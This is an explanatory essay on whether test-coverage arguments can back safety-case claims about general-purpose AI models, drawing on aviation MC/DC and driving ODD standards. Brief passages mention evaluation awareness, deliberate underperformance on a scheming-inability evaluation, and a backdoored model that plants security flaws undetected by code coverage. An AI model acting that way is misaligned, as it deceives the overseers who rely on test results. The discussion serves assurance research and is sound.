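# Can coverage arguments support safety case claims about a general-purpose AI model's behaviour?

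## What a coverage argument is and what it must show

In software testing, coverage is the share of a specified set of items that the tests have exercised, such as lines of code, execution branches, classes of input or, in a neural network, neurons. A coverage argument claims that a system behaves acceptably across its operating domain, the whole range of conditions it will meet, because it passed tests that exercised every relevant item in such a set. Engineers have long made these arguments about aircraft software. Whether anyone can make one about a large language model depends on premises beyond the coverage percentage.

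### Safety cases and defeaters

Coverage arguments belong in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. The system is presumed unsafe until someone shows otherwise. The top-level claim must concern outcomes, so it cannot be "We ran the best available tests", which is a claim about process.

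The argument has the shape of a tree, with one claim at the top, subclaims under it and evidence at the leaves. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, separate two kinds of claim near the leaves. The lower kind concerns "something measured", for instance that the tests achieved MC/DC, a demanding criterion from aircraft software. The kind above it concerns "something useful", for instance that the program contains no unreachable code. A coverage figure is always something measured, and the difficulty lies in the step up. (Even in their example the useful claim is modest. "No unreachable code" is a long way from "safe".)

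A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in a safety case. The recurring example in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) is the doubt that an argument that splits a claim into cases may have overlooked some. Reviewers may refute the doubt. If they confirm it, the developer must change the argument or the system, or openly accept the flaw as a residual risk if it is small enough. Until one of these happens, the claim and every claim above it, including the top-level claim, count as unsupported. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to AI. One overlooked class of inputs can therefore leave the top-level claim unsupported. *Defeater Cards* (2026) lists a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the scope of the claim among the typical grounds for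 recording a defeater, and coverage arguments are especially vulnerable to this objection.

They are even more open to it when the system is a general-purpose model, meaning one built for open-ended use on tasks its developer has not listed, such as a large language model. Buhl and colleagues expect the "stated environment" of such a model to be widespread deployment, with many users doing as they please. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that this is a problem because hazards lie in the environment. That is why the US aviation regulator certifies airplanes, engines and propellers but never software on its own. A carmaker can at least declare an operational design domain, the conditions its system was designed for. The developer of a general-purpose model typically does not know where it will be used, so whoever builds an application on it has to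 describe the environment and search it for hazards.

### Coverage items and coverage criteria

A coverage criterion is a rule that specifies the things a test suite should exercise, called coverage items, and when a test counts as exercising one. Under branch coverage, each branch of the program is an item, and a test exercises a branch if execution passes through it. The glossary of the testing board SL-STB, following the international standard ISO 29119, defines coverage as the percentage of specified items that a suite has exercised.

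Very different coverage criteria have a common form, so one argument can apply to all of them. *Computation in an algebra of test selection criteria* represents a criterion as a set of subsets of the possible inputs. For branch coverage, each branch has one subset, containing every input that leads through it. The subsets may overlap, since a single run passes through many branches. Criteria based on conversation topics or neurons can be represented the same way.

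Coverage measures whether tests exercise an item, not whether they pass. A test that crashes the program counts towards branch coverage just as a passing test does. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) add in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that a suite of only edge cases may find many faults and still cover little.

Kim and colleagues also set out three requirements for a coverage criterion. Adding tests must never lower coverage, so if suite *X* is part of suite *Y*, then *f(X)* ≤ *f(Y)*. Coverage must also not depend on the order of the tests, and it must have a known maximum. They criticise a metric for neural networks that is based on how widely neuron activations vary. If two tests drive a neuron to +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that drive it to +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite contains every test in the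 smaller one. The metric's inventors had proposed counting a test only when it raises the variance, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the ±5 pair comes first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5, whereas if the ±10 pair comes first, the score reaches 100 and the ±5 pair is not counted.

These flaws are serious in a safety case. A developer could improve a falling score by deleting tests, and two auditors with identical tests could report different numbers. The lack of a maximum score is the worst flaw, because without one nobody can state that the tests have exercised everything.

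### The five premises

Suppose a test suite reaches 100 per cent coverage on a well-behaved criterion and the system passes every test. We need five premises to conclude from this that the system behaves acceptably throughout its operating domain.

1. **Completeness.** The coverage items together represent everything that matters in the operating domain.
2. **Exercise.** The suite contains at least one test of every item.
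3. **Oracle.** The test oracle, meaning whatever decides whether an output is acceptable (a specification, a human judge, another model), decides correctly.
4. **Uniformity.** If the system passes one test of an item, it passes on the other inputs that belong to that item.
5. **Carry-over.** The system behaves in deployment as it does under test.

By completeness, any input a user might send belongs to some item. That item has a test, which the system passed and the oracle judged correctly. Uniformity extends the pass from the test to the user's input, and carry-over extends it from the laboratory to the world. The inference is valid, but it fails if any premise is false. The coverage percentage measures only the second premise, that every item has a test.

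The completeness premise is familiar in safety engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, observe that arguments often run through a list of components or hazards. Such a step is deductive only with evidence that the list is complete and that the claim "distributes" over its members, so that what holds of each holds of the whole. The second condition holds automatically for a claim about single outputs, but not where harm builds up over several requests that are each harmless alone. On completeness, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) lists defining it, along with finding a reliable rule for when to stop testing, among the difficulties traditional testing has with machine learning.

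Bloomfield and Rushby treat the soundness of the oracle as a claim that needs its own evidence. In their example, engineers have validated an oracle at length against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, that validation is not evidence that the oracle judges the changed requirements correctly. A developer who checked a grading model against human verdicts on last year's outputs has much the same problem.

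The fifth premise is a basic condition that usually goes unstated in the testing literature. Gaudel and Le Gall (2008), in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*, assume that the program is deterministic and that its results do not depend on hidden internal state. They remark that every testing method assumes something similar, since a "totally erratic system, or a diabolic one" may pass its tests and fail afterwards. A language model that samples its words at random can pass and fail on the same request. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, raises the possibility that the model will behave well during tests and fail afterwards.

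### Where the uniformity premise comes from

The fourth premise has a precise origin. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, began from an ideal test set that contains every case the specification implies. It is generally infinite, so testers pick a finite set *T*, and success on *T* establishes correctness only with the help of hypotheses *H* about the program:

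*H* + Success(*T*) ⇒ Correctness

If a program passes *T* and is still wrong, it violates *H*. Stronger hypotheses buy smaller test sets. At one extreme the tester assumes next to nothing and tests everything; at the other the tester assumes that the program is correct and needs no tests at all. The uniformity hypothesis lies between. For a property φ and a variable *v*, it states that if φ holds for one value *v*₀, then it holds for every value:

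φ(*v*₀) ⇒ for all *v*, φ(*v*)

Bernot and colleagues concede that this is a strong hypothesis and may look unreasonable. They argue that testers often assume it anyway, and that it is better to write it down.

They also show how to make the uniformity assumption less unreasonable. One example is a function that checks whether a list of numbers is in order. A single arbitrary list does not represent all lists well, so they use the definition of "sorted" to split the lists by whether the first two numbers are in order and whether the rest of the list is sorted. That gives four subdomains, and they assume uniformity only within each. Gaudel and Le Gall report that one or two rounds of such splitting are enough in practice for what test engineers regard as good coverage and very good fault detection.

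This success depends on a formal specification, which shows where to divide the inputs, and on a program that an engineer can read to check whether all inputs in a subdomain are treated the same way. A general-purpose model provides neither. Bloomfield and Rushby consider near-complete understanding of how a system works essential to justified confidence in it, and they judge such understanding seldom feasible for learned behaviour. Feakins and colleagues make a related point against safety cases for frontier models, which is that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the reason to consider them safe. Sorting requests into medical, legal and financial questions follows distinctions that matter to people, but nothing guarantees that the network treats two medical questions alike.

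### Two hundred cells

A small calculation shows how much a coverage argument depends on uniformity. Suppose an evaluator divides the space of requests to a model into 200 cells and tests one request drawn at random from each. Suppose also that the cells cover the whole space, the oracle judges every response correctly, and deployment matches the test conditions. Coverage is then 100 per cent, and uniformity within the cells is the only assumption still in doubt.

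Suppose first that the model fails on 1 input in 100 in every cell. Each test passes with probability 0.99, so the chance that all 200 pass is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Now suppose that the model fails on 1 input in 100 in one cell and never in the others. The other 199 tests are certain to pass, so the whole suite has a 99 per cent chance of passing.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend weighing evidence by how much likelier it is under a claim than under the claim's negation, and one measure they cite, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

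(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)).

The score is near 0 when the evidence is weak and reaches 1 when the evidence would be impossible if the claim were false. Suppose the claim *c* is that the model never fails, and the evidence *e* is that it passes all 200 tests, one in each of 200 cells. If the alternative is that the model fails 1 per cent of the time in every cell, the score is about 0.76. If the alternative is that it fails at that rate in only one cell, the score is 0.005, so the evidence is almost worthless. Reducing the chance of missing the bad cell to below 5 per cent takes 299 tests in that cell. Since nobody knows which cell it is, every cell needs 299 tests, for a total of 59,800.

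A suite with one test per cell is certain to expose any cell where the model fails on every input, but it is bad at finding rare failures within a cell. Those rare failures are the more worrying case for a general-purpose model that answers most requests of a given kind well and a few badly.

### Cannot, will not, rarely

How much this matters depends on the safety case's top-level claim. Coverage might support a claim that the model cannot do something, that it will not do it, or that it does it less often than a stated rate.

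An inability argument, as Buhl and colleagues call it, claims that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The items to cover are tasks that require the capability and methods of eliciting it, and the model's failure on those tasks supports the claim. If every route to a harm requires the same skill, a developer can test for that skill without listing the model's uses, which suits a general-purpose model. But the argument still needs a form of the uniformity premise, that failure on the chosen tasks indicates failure on all the others, under any prompting and with any tools. Google DeepMind, for example, argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth and situational awareness to do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, judged that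 the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked these abilities on the tasks in the suite, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in deployment. A model that deliberately underperformed would produce the same test results.

A "will not" claim means that the model has the capability but will not use it harmfully. A single counterexample refutes the claim, even if only one cell is bad, so the claim needs all five premises at full strength.

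A "rarely" claim is weaker. It sets an upper limit on the failure rate, the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution produces an unacceptable output. Buhl and colleagues sketch a related target, in which the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more must stay below one in ten million. Random sampling can replace the uniformity premise because the claim allows some failures, but the claim then needs an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs the system meets in use. In the example with one bad cell, the model fails on 1 request in 20,000 if users spread their requests evenly over the 200 cells. With the same model and the same clean test report, it fails on 1 in 200 if half of all requests fall in the bad cell.

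## Structural coverage in aircraft software

Airliner software is among the most favourable cases for a coverage argument. Engineers can read the program and its requirements, regulators demand a coverage figure, and the safety record is excellent. Even so, the coverage figure supports a narrower claim than it seems to.

### What each level demands

Developers of airborne software usually get regulators' approval by following a document called DO-178. The current edition, DO-178C, came out in December 2011. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* notes that its stated purpose is the same as in the previous edition, DO-178B. A safety assessment of the whole system gives each piece of software a level, from E, where a malfunction would not affect safety, to A, where it could be catastrophic.

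*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains what each level requires. Level D software needs tests of its high-level requirements but no structural coverage. Level C adds tests of the low-level requirements and statement coverage, which requires every executable statement to run at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, which requires every decision (a true-or-false expression such as "A or B") to come out true in one test and false in another. Level A adds MC/DC, which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision (here A and B) can change the outcome by itself. The tutorial was written under DO-178B, but DO-178C kept these rules.

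The weaker criteria miss simple mistakes. Suppose a program should run a statement if *x* > 1 and *y* = 0. A test with *x* = 2 and *y* = 0 achieves statement coverage, but the statement would still run if the programmer had typed "or" for "and". For the decision "A or B", decision coverage accepts two tests, one with only A true and one with both conditions false. B is false in both, so a program that checked only A would pass. MC/DC requires a third test in which only B is true.

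Testing every combination of inputs would catch all such mistakes, but a decision with *n* inputs has 2ⁿ combinations. Hayhurst and colleagues calculate that testing a decision with 36 inputs this way would take almost 22 years at 100 tests a second. MC/DC generally needs a minimum of *n* + 1 tests, which here is 37. In the level A software of five airborne systems, two of about 20,000 Boolean expressions had 36 or more conditions. About four in five had only one condition, and for those, MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage.

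### Requirements first, coverage second

Engineers write the tests from the requirements and measure coverage afterwards, because a tester who works from the code cannot discover a requirement that nobody implemented and is likely to take whatever the code outputs as the expected result. Tests written from the requirements avoid both problems but can miss code that does something nobody asked for. So engineers look at which code the tests left uncovered and find out why it is there.

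Hayhurst and colleagues list four possible reasons. The tests may have missed a requirement, in which case the developers add a test. The requirements may omit something necessary that the code does, in which case the developers write the missing requirement and test it. The code may be dead, meaning that it serves no requirement and the program never uses it, so the developers remove it. Or the code may be deactivated, meaning that the developers left it in on purpose, perhaps for a different model of aircraft. They can keep deactivated code, but they have to explain it and show that it will not run by accident.

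Developers may not write a test from the uncovered code just to raise the coverage figure. Any test they add has to follow from a requirement. Under the official guidance, code also counts as exercised only if someone has compared its behaviour with the requirement it traces to. A coverage tool cannot check that because it records only which code ran.

Incomplete coverage can reveal a mistake that every test has missed. In one of the tutorial's examples, the requirement is "A and (B xor C)", where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true, and the programmer has typed B instead of A. All four tests pass. But coverage of the faulty code is incomplete, and no further test can complete it, because whenever B is false the whole expression is false, whatever the value of "B xor C". An engineer who tries to write the missing test has to go back to the requirement and finds the typing error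 there.

Aviation also has a mild version of the carry-over problem. To record coverage, a tool usually adds probes to the program, so the tested program differs slightly from the one that flies. Developers therefore typically run the same tests on both versions and compare the results.

### Four tests out of eight

Ground spoilers are panels on an aircraft's wings that destroy lift after landing. Suppose they should deploy if the aircraft is on the ground (A) and either the pilot (B) or an automatic system (C) commands it. The requirement is "A and (B or C)". Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC: TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT, where TTF means that A and B are true and C is false.

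TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the outcome changes from true to false, so A independently affects the outcome. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFT and TFF for C.

Now suppose the programmer types "xor" instead of "or". The faulty code gives the right answer in all four tests and achieves full MC/DC, since the same three pairs of tests show that each condition affects the faulty expression too. It fails only on TTT, when the aircraft is on the ground and both the pilot and the automatic system command the spoilers, which is not an unusual situation.

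Hayhurst and Veerhusen use the same four tests in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* to show a different mistake. Misplaced brackets turn the requirement into "(A and B) or C", and this code also passes the tests with full MC/DC. If we have read the letters correctly, the automatic system could now deploy the spoilers in flight.

| Input (A, B, C) | In the suite? | A and (B or C), correct | A and (B xor C) | (A and B) or C |
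|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | yes | T | T | T |
| FTF | yes | F | F | F |
| TFF | yes | F | F | F |
| TFT | yes | T | T | T |
| TTT | no | T | **F** | T |
| FTT | no | F | F | **T** |
| FFT | no | F | F | **T** |
| FFF | no | F | F | F |

MC/DC is better at catching some other mistakes. If a programmer types C for B in the decision "A and B", an engineer could have chosen any of eight minimal test sets. Hayhurst and Veerhusen found that six of these produce a wrong output and a seventh leaves coverage incomplete, so only one fails to reveal the mistake. They found no clear pattern for misplaced brackets.

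Each pair of tests supports a claim about the effect of one condition while the others stay fixed. Extending that claim to other settings of those conditions requires the uniformity premise, which does not hold for the faulty spoiler code. When A is true and C is false, B has the effect it should. When A and C are both true, the spoilers should deploy whether or not B is true, but in the faulty code they don't deploy when B is true.

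### Running a fault is not enough

Why can tests run faulty code again and again without exposing it? The computer scientist Jeffrey Voas split the route from a fault to a visible failure into three steps. A test must execute the faulty code. The fault must then infect the program's state, which means that it produces a wrong internal value. Finally, the wrong value must propagate to an output that someone checks. The probability that a random input exposes the fault is the product of three probabilities:

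P(failure) = P(execution) × P(infection | execution) × P(propagation | infection)

This example uses the spoiler code with "xor" and assumes that all eight inputs are equally likely and that the program always evaluates the whole expression. Every input executes the fault, so the first probability is 1. The fault produces a wrong value only if B and C are both true, which has probability 1/4. That wrong value changes the outcome only if A is true, which has probability 1/2. The product is 1/8, which matches the single failure in the table. On the input FTT, the program computes a wrong intermediate value, but the outcome is still correct because the aircraft is in the air and the spoilers stay shut whatever that value is.

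Statement coverage requires only that each statement be executed. Under MC/DC, a test counts towards a condition only if the condition's effect reaches the outcome of the decision. Hayhurst and colleagues call a failure to reach the outcome "masking", and their method for checking MC/DC discards masked tests. But MC/DC does not require the outcome to affect anything a tester observes.

This leads to an objection about how programmers write decisions. Suppose the programmer splits the spoiler decision over two lines:

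1. commanded := B or C
2. deploy := A and commanded

The program behaves as before, yet three tests (TTF, FFT and TFF) now give full MC/DC of both lines, where the single line needed four. C is true in only one of these tests, and in that test the aircraft is in the air, so no test shows the automatic system affecting the spoilers. A program that left out C would pass all three tests, although in this small case coverage of the second line would fall below 100 per cent and reveal the mistake. Hayhurst and colleagues use an equivalent example to warn that achieving MC/DC for each part of an expression does not always achieve it for the whole expression.

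Two programs that behave identically can therefore need different amounts of testing, depending on how they are written. Their developers could both report 100 per cent coverage even though one tested more thoroughly than the other. This is awkward for a safety case, because its claims are about behaviour.

MC/DC also concerns single decisions, but a program's behaviour depends on how decisions combine. Achieving 100 per cent MC/DC therefore does not ensure that all execution paths are thoroughly tested, although NASA's *SWE-219*, which requires it for safety-critical components, gives the rationale that it "ensures thorough testing of all execution paths". For example, a program with 20 independent "if" statements in a row, each with one condition, has 2²⁰ paths, more than a million. Two tests achieve MC/DC for this program, one with every condition true and one with every condition false.

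### Coverage and fault detection

The industry has long disputed whether MC/DC is worth its cost. Hayhurst and Veerhusen report a 1999 survey in which more than 75 per cent of respondents found the requirement difficult to meet and 74 per cent called the cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Many developers also doubted that it found many errors. In response, they cite Dupuy and Leveson's study of the software for the HETE-2 satellite. The tests added to reach MC/DC found important errors in code that functional testing had left uncovered, and cost not much more than reaching a weaker criterion. This is a single case, but it involved real errors in a relevant kind of software.

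Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random test suites from the developers' own tests for five large Java systems. To measure how well each suite found faults, they made thousands of small changes to the code, such as negating a condition, and counted how many the suite detected. Across suites of all sizes, coverage and fault detection rose together, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger suites tend to have more of both, and when they compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlation always fell, typically to a low or moderate level. It fell to roughly zero for one system, Joda Time, but stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 for another, Apache POI.

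Inozemtseva and Holmes found that stricter types of coverage predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage, and suggested that aviation's MC/DC mandate may therefore raise costs without necessarily raising quality. This suggestion goes further than their data. They measured a criterion related to MC/DC, and the developers' complete suites reached only 9 to 70 per cent coverage on it, so none of their samples resembled a level A suite. Some earlier studies had found that coverage is linked to fault detection only when it is very high.

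Holmes later co-wrote a criticism of the method itself, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). They point out that if coverage and suite size rise together, holding size fixed is bound to weaken the correlation between coverage and fault detection, so we can't infer from the drop which of the two matters. Developers also write each test to exercise something, rather than setting out to write a fixed number of tests.

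So Chen and colleagues imitated that process on 231 real faults in Java programs. They picked tests in random order and kept each test that covered something new. The resulting suites were better at detecting the faults than random suites of the same size. They also studied the effect of cutting a suite that detects a fault down to a smaller one with the same coverage. The smaller suites lost a substantial part of their ability to detect the fault, so some of the tests that added no coverage had helped to detect it.

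These results are more consistent than the papers' titles suggest. Uncovered code is a good guide to where to test next, but reaching full coverage is a poor reason to stop testing, because test suites with equal coverage can differ widely in the faults they find.

Coverage may be an even weaker guide to fault detection when a developer makes it the target. A tool can generate inputs automatically until it has covered every item, which is tempting where a standard demands the figure. Gay, Staats and colleagues examined this practice, with avionics in mind, in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*. They found that satisfying a criterion could be a poor indication of how many faults a suite would find, and that random suites of the same size often did as well or better. A generator uses the easiest input that reaches an item, and with that input the effect of a fault is often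 masked before it reaches the output. An engineer who starts from a requirement at least has a reason to care about the output. *Moving the Goalposts*, a related paper by the same group, concludes that satisfying a coverage criterion is not enough.

### What the safety record supports

The best evidence for the aviation approach is the safety record of the aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby state that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step that checks whether a program meets its requirements. This is so even though verification relies on methods they call "quite elementary", mainly code reviews, static analysis (automated inspection of the code without running it) and testing. They trace all modern aircraft failures to requirements validation, which should establish whether the requirements deal with every hazard, and to the hazard analysis and other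 work that feeds into it.

They use the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as their example. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down, and the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Full coverage of the MCAS code would not have exposed this, because tests written from a flawed requirement only check that the program meets that requirement.

It is hard to tell how much of aircraft software's good record is due to coverage. All level A software has to achieve MC/DC and also go through reviews, analysis and the other DO-178 objectives, so there is no comparison group. Rushby (2016) said in a talk, "We don't really know why DO-178B worked". The standard lists objectives without stating the argument that meeting them makes software safe enough. Holloway began to reconstruct that argument in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, and chose the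 claims about test coverage as one of two places to start. Holloway and Graydon (2018) continued the work in *Explicate ’78*, a report for the US aviation regulator.

If engineers derived tests from the requirements, the program passed them, and the coverage analysis left no code unexplained, there is reason to think that the program does what its requirements state and little else. Concluding that the program is safe also requires the hazard analysis.

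### Moving the decision into the weights

Even this modest argument needs behaviour to be visible in the structure of the code. Take the spoiler decision once more, count true as 1 and false as 0, and write it as

2A + B + C ≥ 3.

This is the same function as "A and (B or C)", because the sum reaches 3 only when A and at least one of B and C are true. A simple artificial neuron works the same way, here with weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 3.

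The code now contains one comparison, which counts as a single condition. Full MC/DC takes two tests, one where the comparison is true and one where it is false, so TTT and FFF are enough. If the weights are changed to 1, 1 and 1, the spoilers deploy only when all three conditions are true. The pilot's command alone no longer works, but the code still passes both tests with full MC/DC. If the threshold is also lowered to 1, the code again passes with full coverage, even though any one condition now deploys the spoilers, including a command in flight.

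In their tutorial, Hayhurst and colleagues discuss a related problem. Some programs pack several true-or-false conditions into the bits of one number and combine them in a single operation. Some people argued that MC/DC does not apply to such operations because they are only arithmetic. Hayhurst and colleagues reply that a developer could then avoid the criterion entirely by writing every decision that way. MC/DC can also miss errors in numerical comparisons. If a requirement is to test whether *x* ≤ 5000, the inputs −30,000 and 30,000 give full MC/DC even if the programmer typed 500 instead. A neural network consists almost entirely of this kind of arithmetic, and no programmer chose its numbers.

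The program that runs a large language model is mostly a few loops over layers, matrix multiplications and simple functions applied to each number. One ordinary prompt runs most of this code. If one of those functions has a branch, for instance to replace negative values with zero, the thousands of values in a single layer normally take both sides of it. A few more inputs cover the rest, such as an empty prompt, a prompt that is too long and one whose answer reaches the length limit.

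If a developer replaces the weights with those of a model of the same design trained to plant security flaws in the code it writes, the program that runs the model does not change, and the same few inputs still cover it fully. The two coverage reports are identical, so code coverage cannot be evidence about which of the two models a developer has built. Requiring the tests to exercise every weight does not help much, because in a network where every layer uses all its weights, the first input exercises all of them.

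A second obstacle is that weights trace to no requirement. For an uncovered line of aircraft code, an engineer can ask what the line is for and then add a test, add a requirement or delete the line. Training sets billions of weights together by fitting them to examples, and nobody can name the requirement that a particular weight implements. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe a duty they call "innocuity", which requires developers to show that any part of a system not derived from its requirements has no unacceptable impact. They have in mind cases such as a software library that someone installs whole to use a few functions. In a general-purpose model, that duty would extend to all of the weights, and nobody understands them well enough to fulfil it. This is why researchers proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for code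 coverage, and why EASA, the European aviation regulator, has separate rules for machine learning.

Code coverage is still useful for the ordinary software around a model. Suppose an AI agent may run a command only if the user has approved the task and the command either is read-only or runs in an isolated environment. This rule has the form "A and (B or C)" again, and engineers can read the code that implements it and trace that code to a requirement. They can test all eight combinations, which supports a strong claim about the check itself. But if another model decides whether a command is read-only, coverage shows only that the check handles "yes" and "no" correctly. It doesn't show that the other model's answer is right, because that depends on the model's weights.

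## Coverage of a defined operating domain in driving and aviation

Tests can cover the conditions a system meets instead of its code. This suits neural networks because engineers can list kinds of weather, roads or positions of other aircraft without knowing what any weight does. Carmakers and aviation regulators have both used this approach, and a 2026 study of a collision-avoidance system uses it to calculate a coverage percentage.

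### Describing where a vehicle may drive

SAE J3016, a classification of driving automation from the engineering society SAE, defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function. An ODD can limit the weather, place and time of day, and can require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent. The classification runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over on request. At level 4, no person needs to take over while the system stays inside its ODD.

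ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually known as ISO 34503, gives developers a common vocabulary for writing an ODD. It sorts operating conditions under three headings: scenery (lanes, junctions, road surfaces and other fixed features), environmental conditions (weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity), and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). It divides each heading into finer attributes, for example splitting weather into temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall.

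Under the standard, developers must measure how much of the ODD their test scenarios cover. But whoever writes the ODD chooses its level of detail. A developer who lists rain as one item can cover it with one drive in the rain, while a developer who lists four intensities of rain needs four drives. A coverage percentage therefore means little without the list of items used to calculate it.

An ODD also leaves out events. "Motorway, night, heavy rain" is a combination of ODD attributes. A scenario adds what other road users do, such as a lorry ahead braking, swerving or shedding its load. Tests could therefore cover every combination of attributes without including any of these events.

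ISO acknowledges that in practice no definition of an operational design domain (ODD) will capture everything in a vehicle's operating environment. The ODD's boundary must therefore be objective, and the vehicle needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it crosses that boundary. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* argues that an ODD can narrow what a safety case has to prove, but that the developer must then also show that the vehicle will not leave the ODD, for example with runtime checks.

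ISO 34503 applies mainly to level 3 and 4 vehicles. It states that a level 5 vehicle has an unlimited ODD because it can operate everywhere. An unlimited ODD has no boundary, so there is no total number of items from which to calculate a coverage percentage. A general-purpose model resembles a level 5 vehicle in this respect.

### Scenarios nobody has thought of

A car can be dangerous even when nothing in it has broken, for instance if its camera cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448 (2022), the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", deals with such hazards. It divides scenarios into four areas according to whether the developers know of them and whether the system is hazardous in them. Developers have to shrink the two unsafe areas, known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

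Full coverage of a catalogue of known scenarios shows that the developers ran every scenario on the current version of the system, including those that once caused problems. If a fix works, the scenario moves from known unsafe to known safe, at least at the speeds and distances they tested.

Unknown scenarios appear in neither the numerator nor the denominator of that figure, so 100 per cent coverage does not indicate how many remain. Coverage of ODD attributes can still help to find some of them. Suppose the tests include heavy rain and low sun but never both together. A table of combinations shows the gap, and an engineer runs the missing test. If the car fails to see a pedestrian, an unknown hazard has become known, and if it passes, the scenario has moved from unknown safe to known safe. But the table cannot reveal a hazard that depends on an attribute nobody included, such as a newly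 popular jacket fabric that the camera detects poorly.

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) call data that fall into this gap "novelty" data. Such data lie within the stated range of every parameter, but would lie outside a properly described ODD, which would have at least one more parameter. Their example is a machine-learning component for takeoff whose ODD has two parameters: speed, from Mach 0 to 0.4, and altitude, from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. Either the engineers meant to exclude such aircraft, or they missed a requirement and will discover the omission in service.

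Suppose the ODD was meant to exclude heavy cargo aircraft. A heavy cargo aircraft passing Mach 0.3 still counts as inside the ODD, because weight is not one of its parameters. Tests with lighter aircraft at the same speed and altitude cover that part of the ODD, so the coverage figure shows no gap. The completeness premise can therefore fail even when every stated parameter is fully covered.

### What EASA asks of machine learning

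In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), the European aviation regulator EASA first asks applicants to define the ODD's parameters. Specialists should then review whether the parameters, their ranges and their interdependencies are correct and complete. The premise that this definition is complete therefore rests on expert judgement, as in a conventional hazard analysis.

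For Objective DM-08, the applicant should confirm that the ODD and the data sets are appropriate. Under the guidance for meeting this objective, the test data should also cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Data are complete if they include examples from every part of the ODD, and representative if they reflect how often conditions occur in service. A test set with the same number of examples for every condition is complete, but it is representative only if all conditions are equally common.

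EASA does not specify how much completeness is "necessary". For another objective, LM-16, its guidance is to evaluate the model's performance across "all pairs of ODD parameters", which are far fewer than all combinations. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have issued no guidelines on which tools and methods to use for such objectives. However, EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, from a research project for the regulator, includes a grid for choosing among methods of checking completeness and representativeness.

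The concept paper is guidance, and the binding rules are still being developed. EASA's first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It responds to the EU's AI Act, and EASA intends it to allow AI into more areas of aviation later. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet answered them in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal, which will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation, was planned for 2026 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*) but had not appeared by September. In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation (EASA, 2026).

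The matching industry standard is late too. SAE and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, are jointly writing it as ARP6983 / ED-324, and the ODD concepts of Kaakai and colleagues are part of its groundwork. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

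### Counting the encounters of a collision-avoidance system

VerticalCAS is a collision-avoidance system under development that advises pilots how to change their vertical speed when another aircraft comes close. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) use an AI version of it to show how a developer might demonstrate the completeness that EASA asks for. They interpret this requirement strictly, to mean that tests must reach every relevant combination of conditions, however unlikely.

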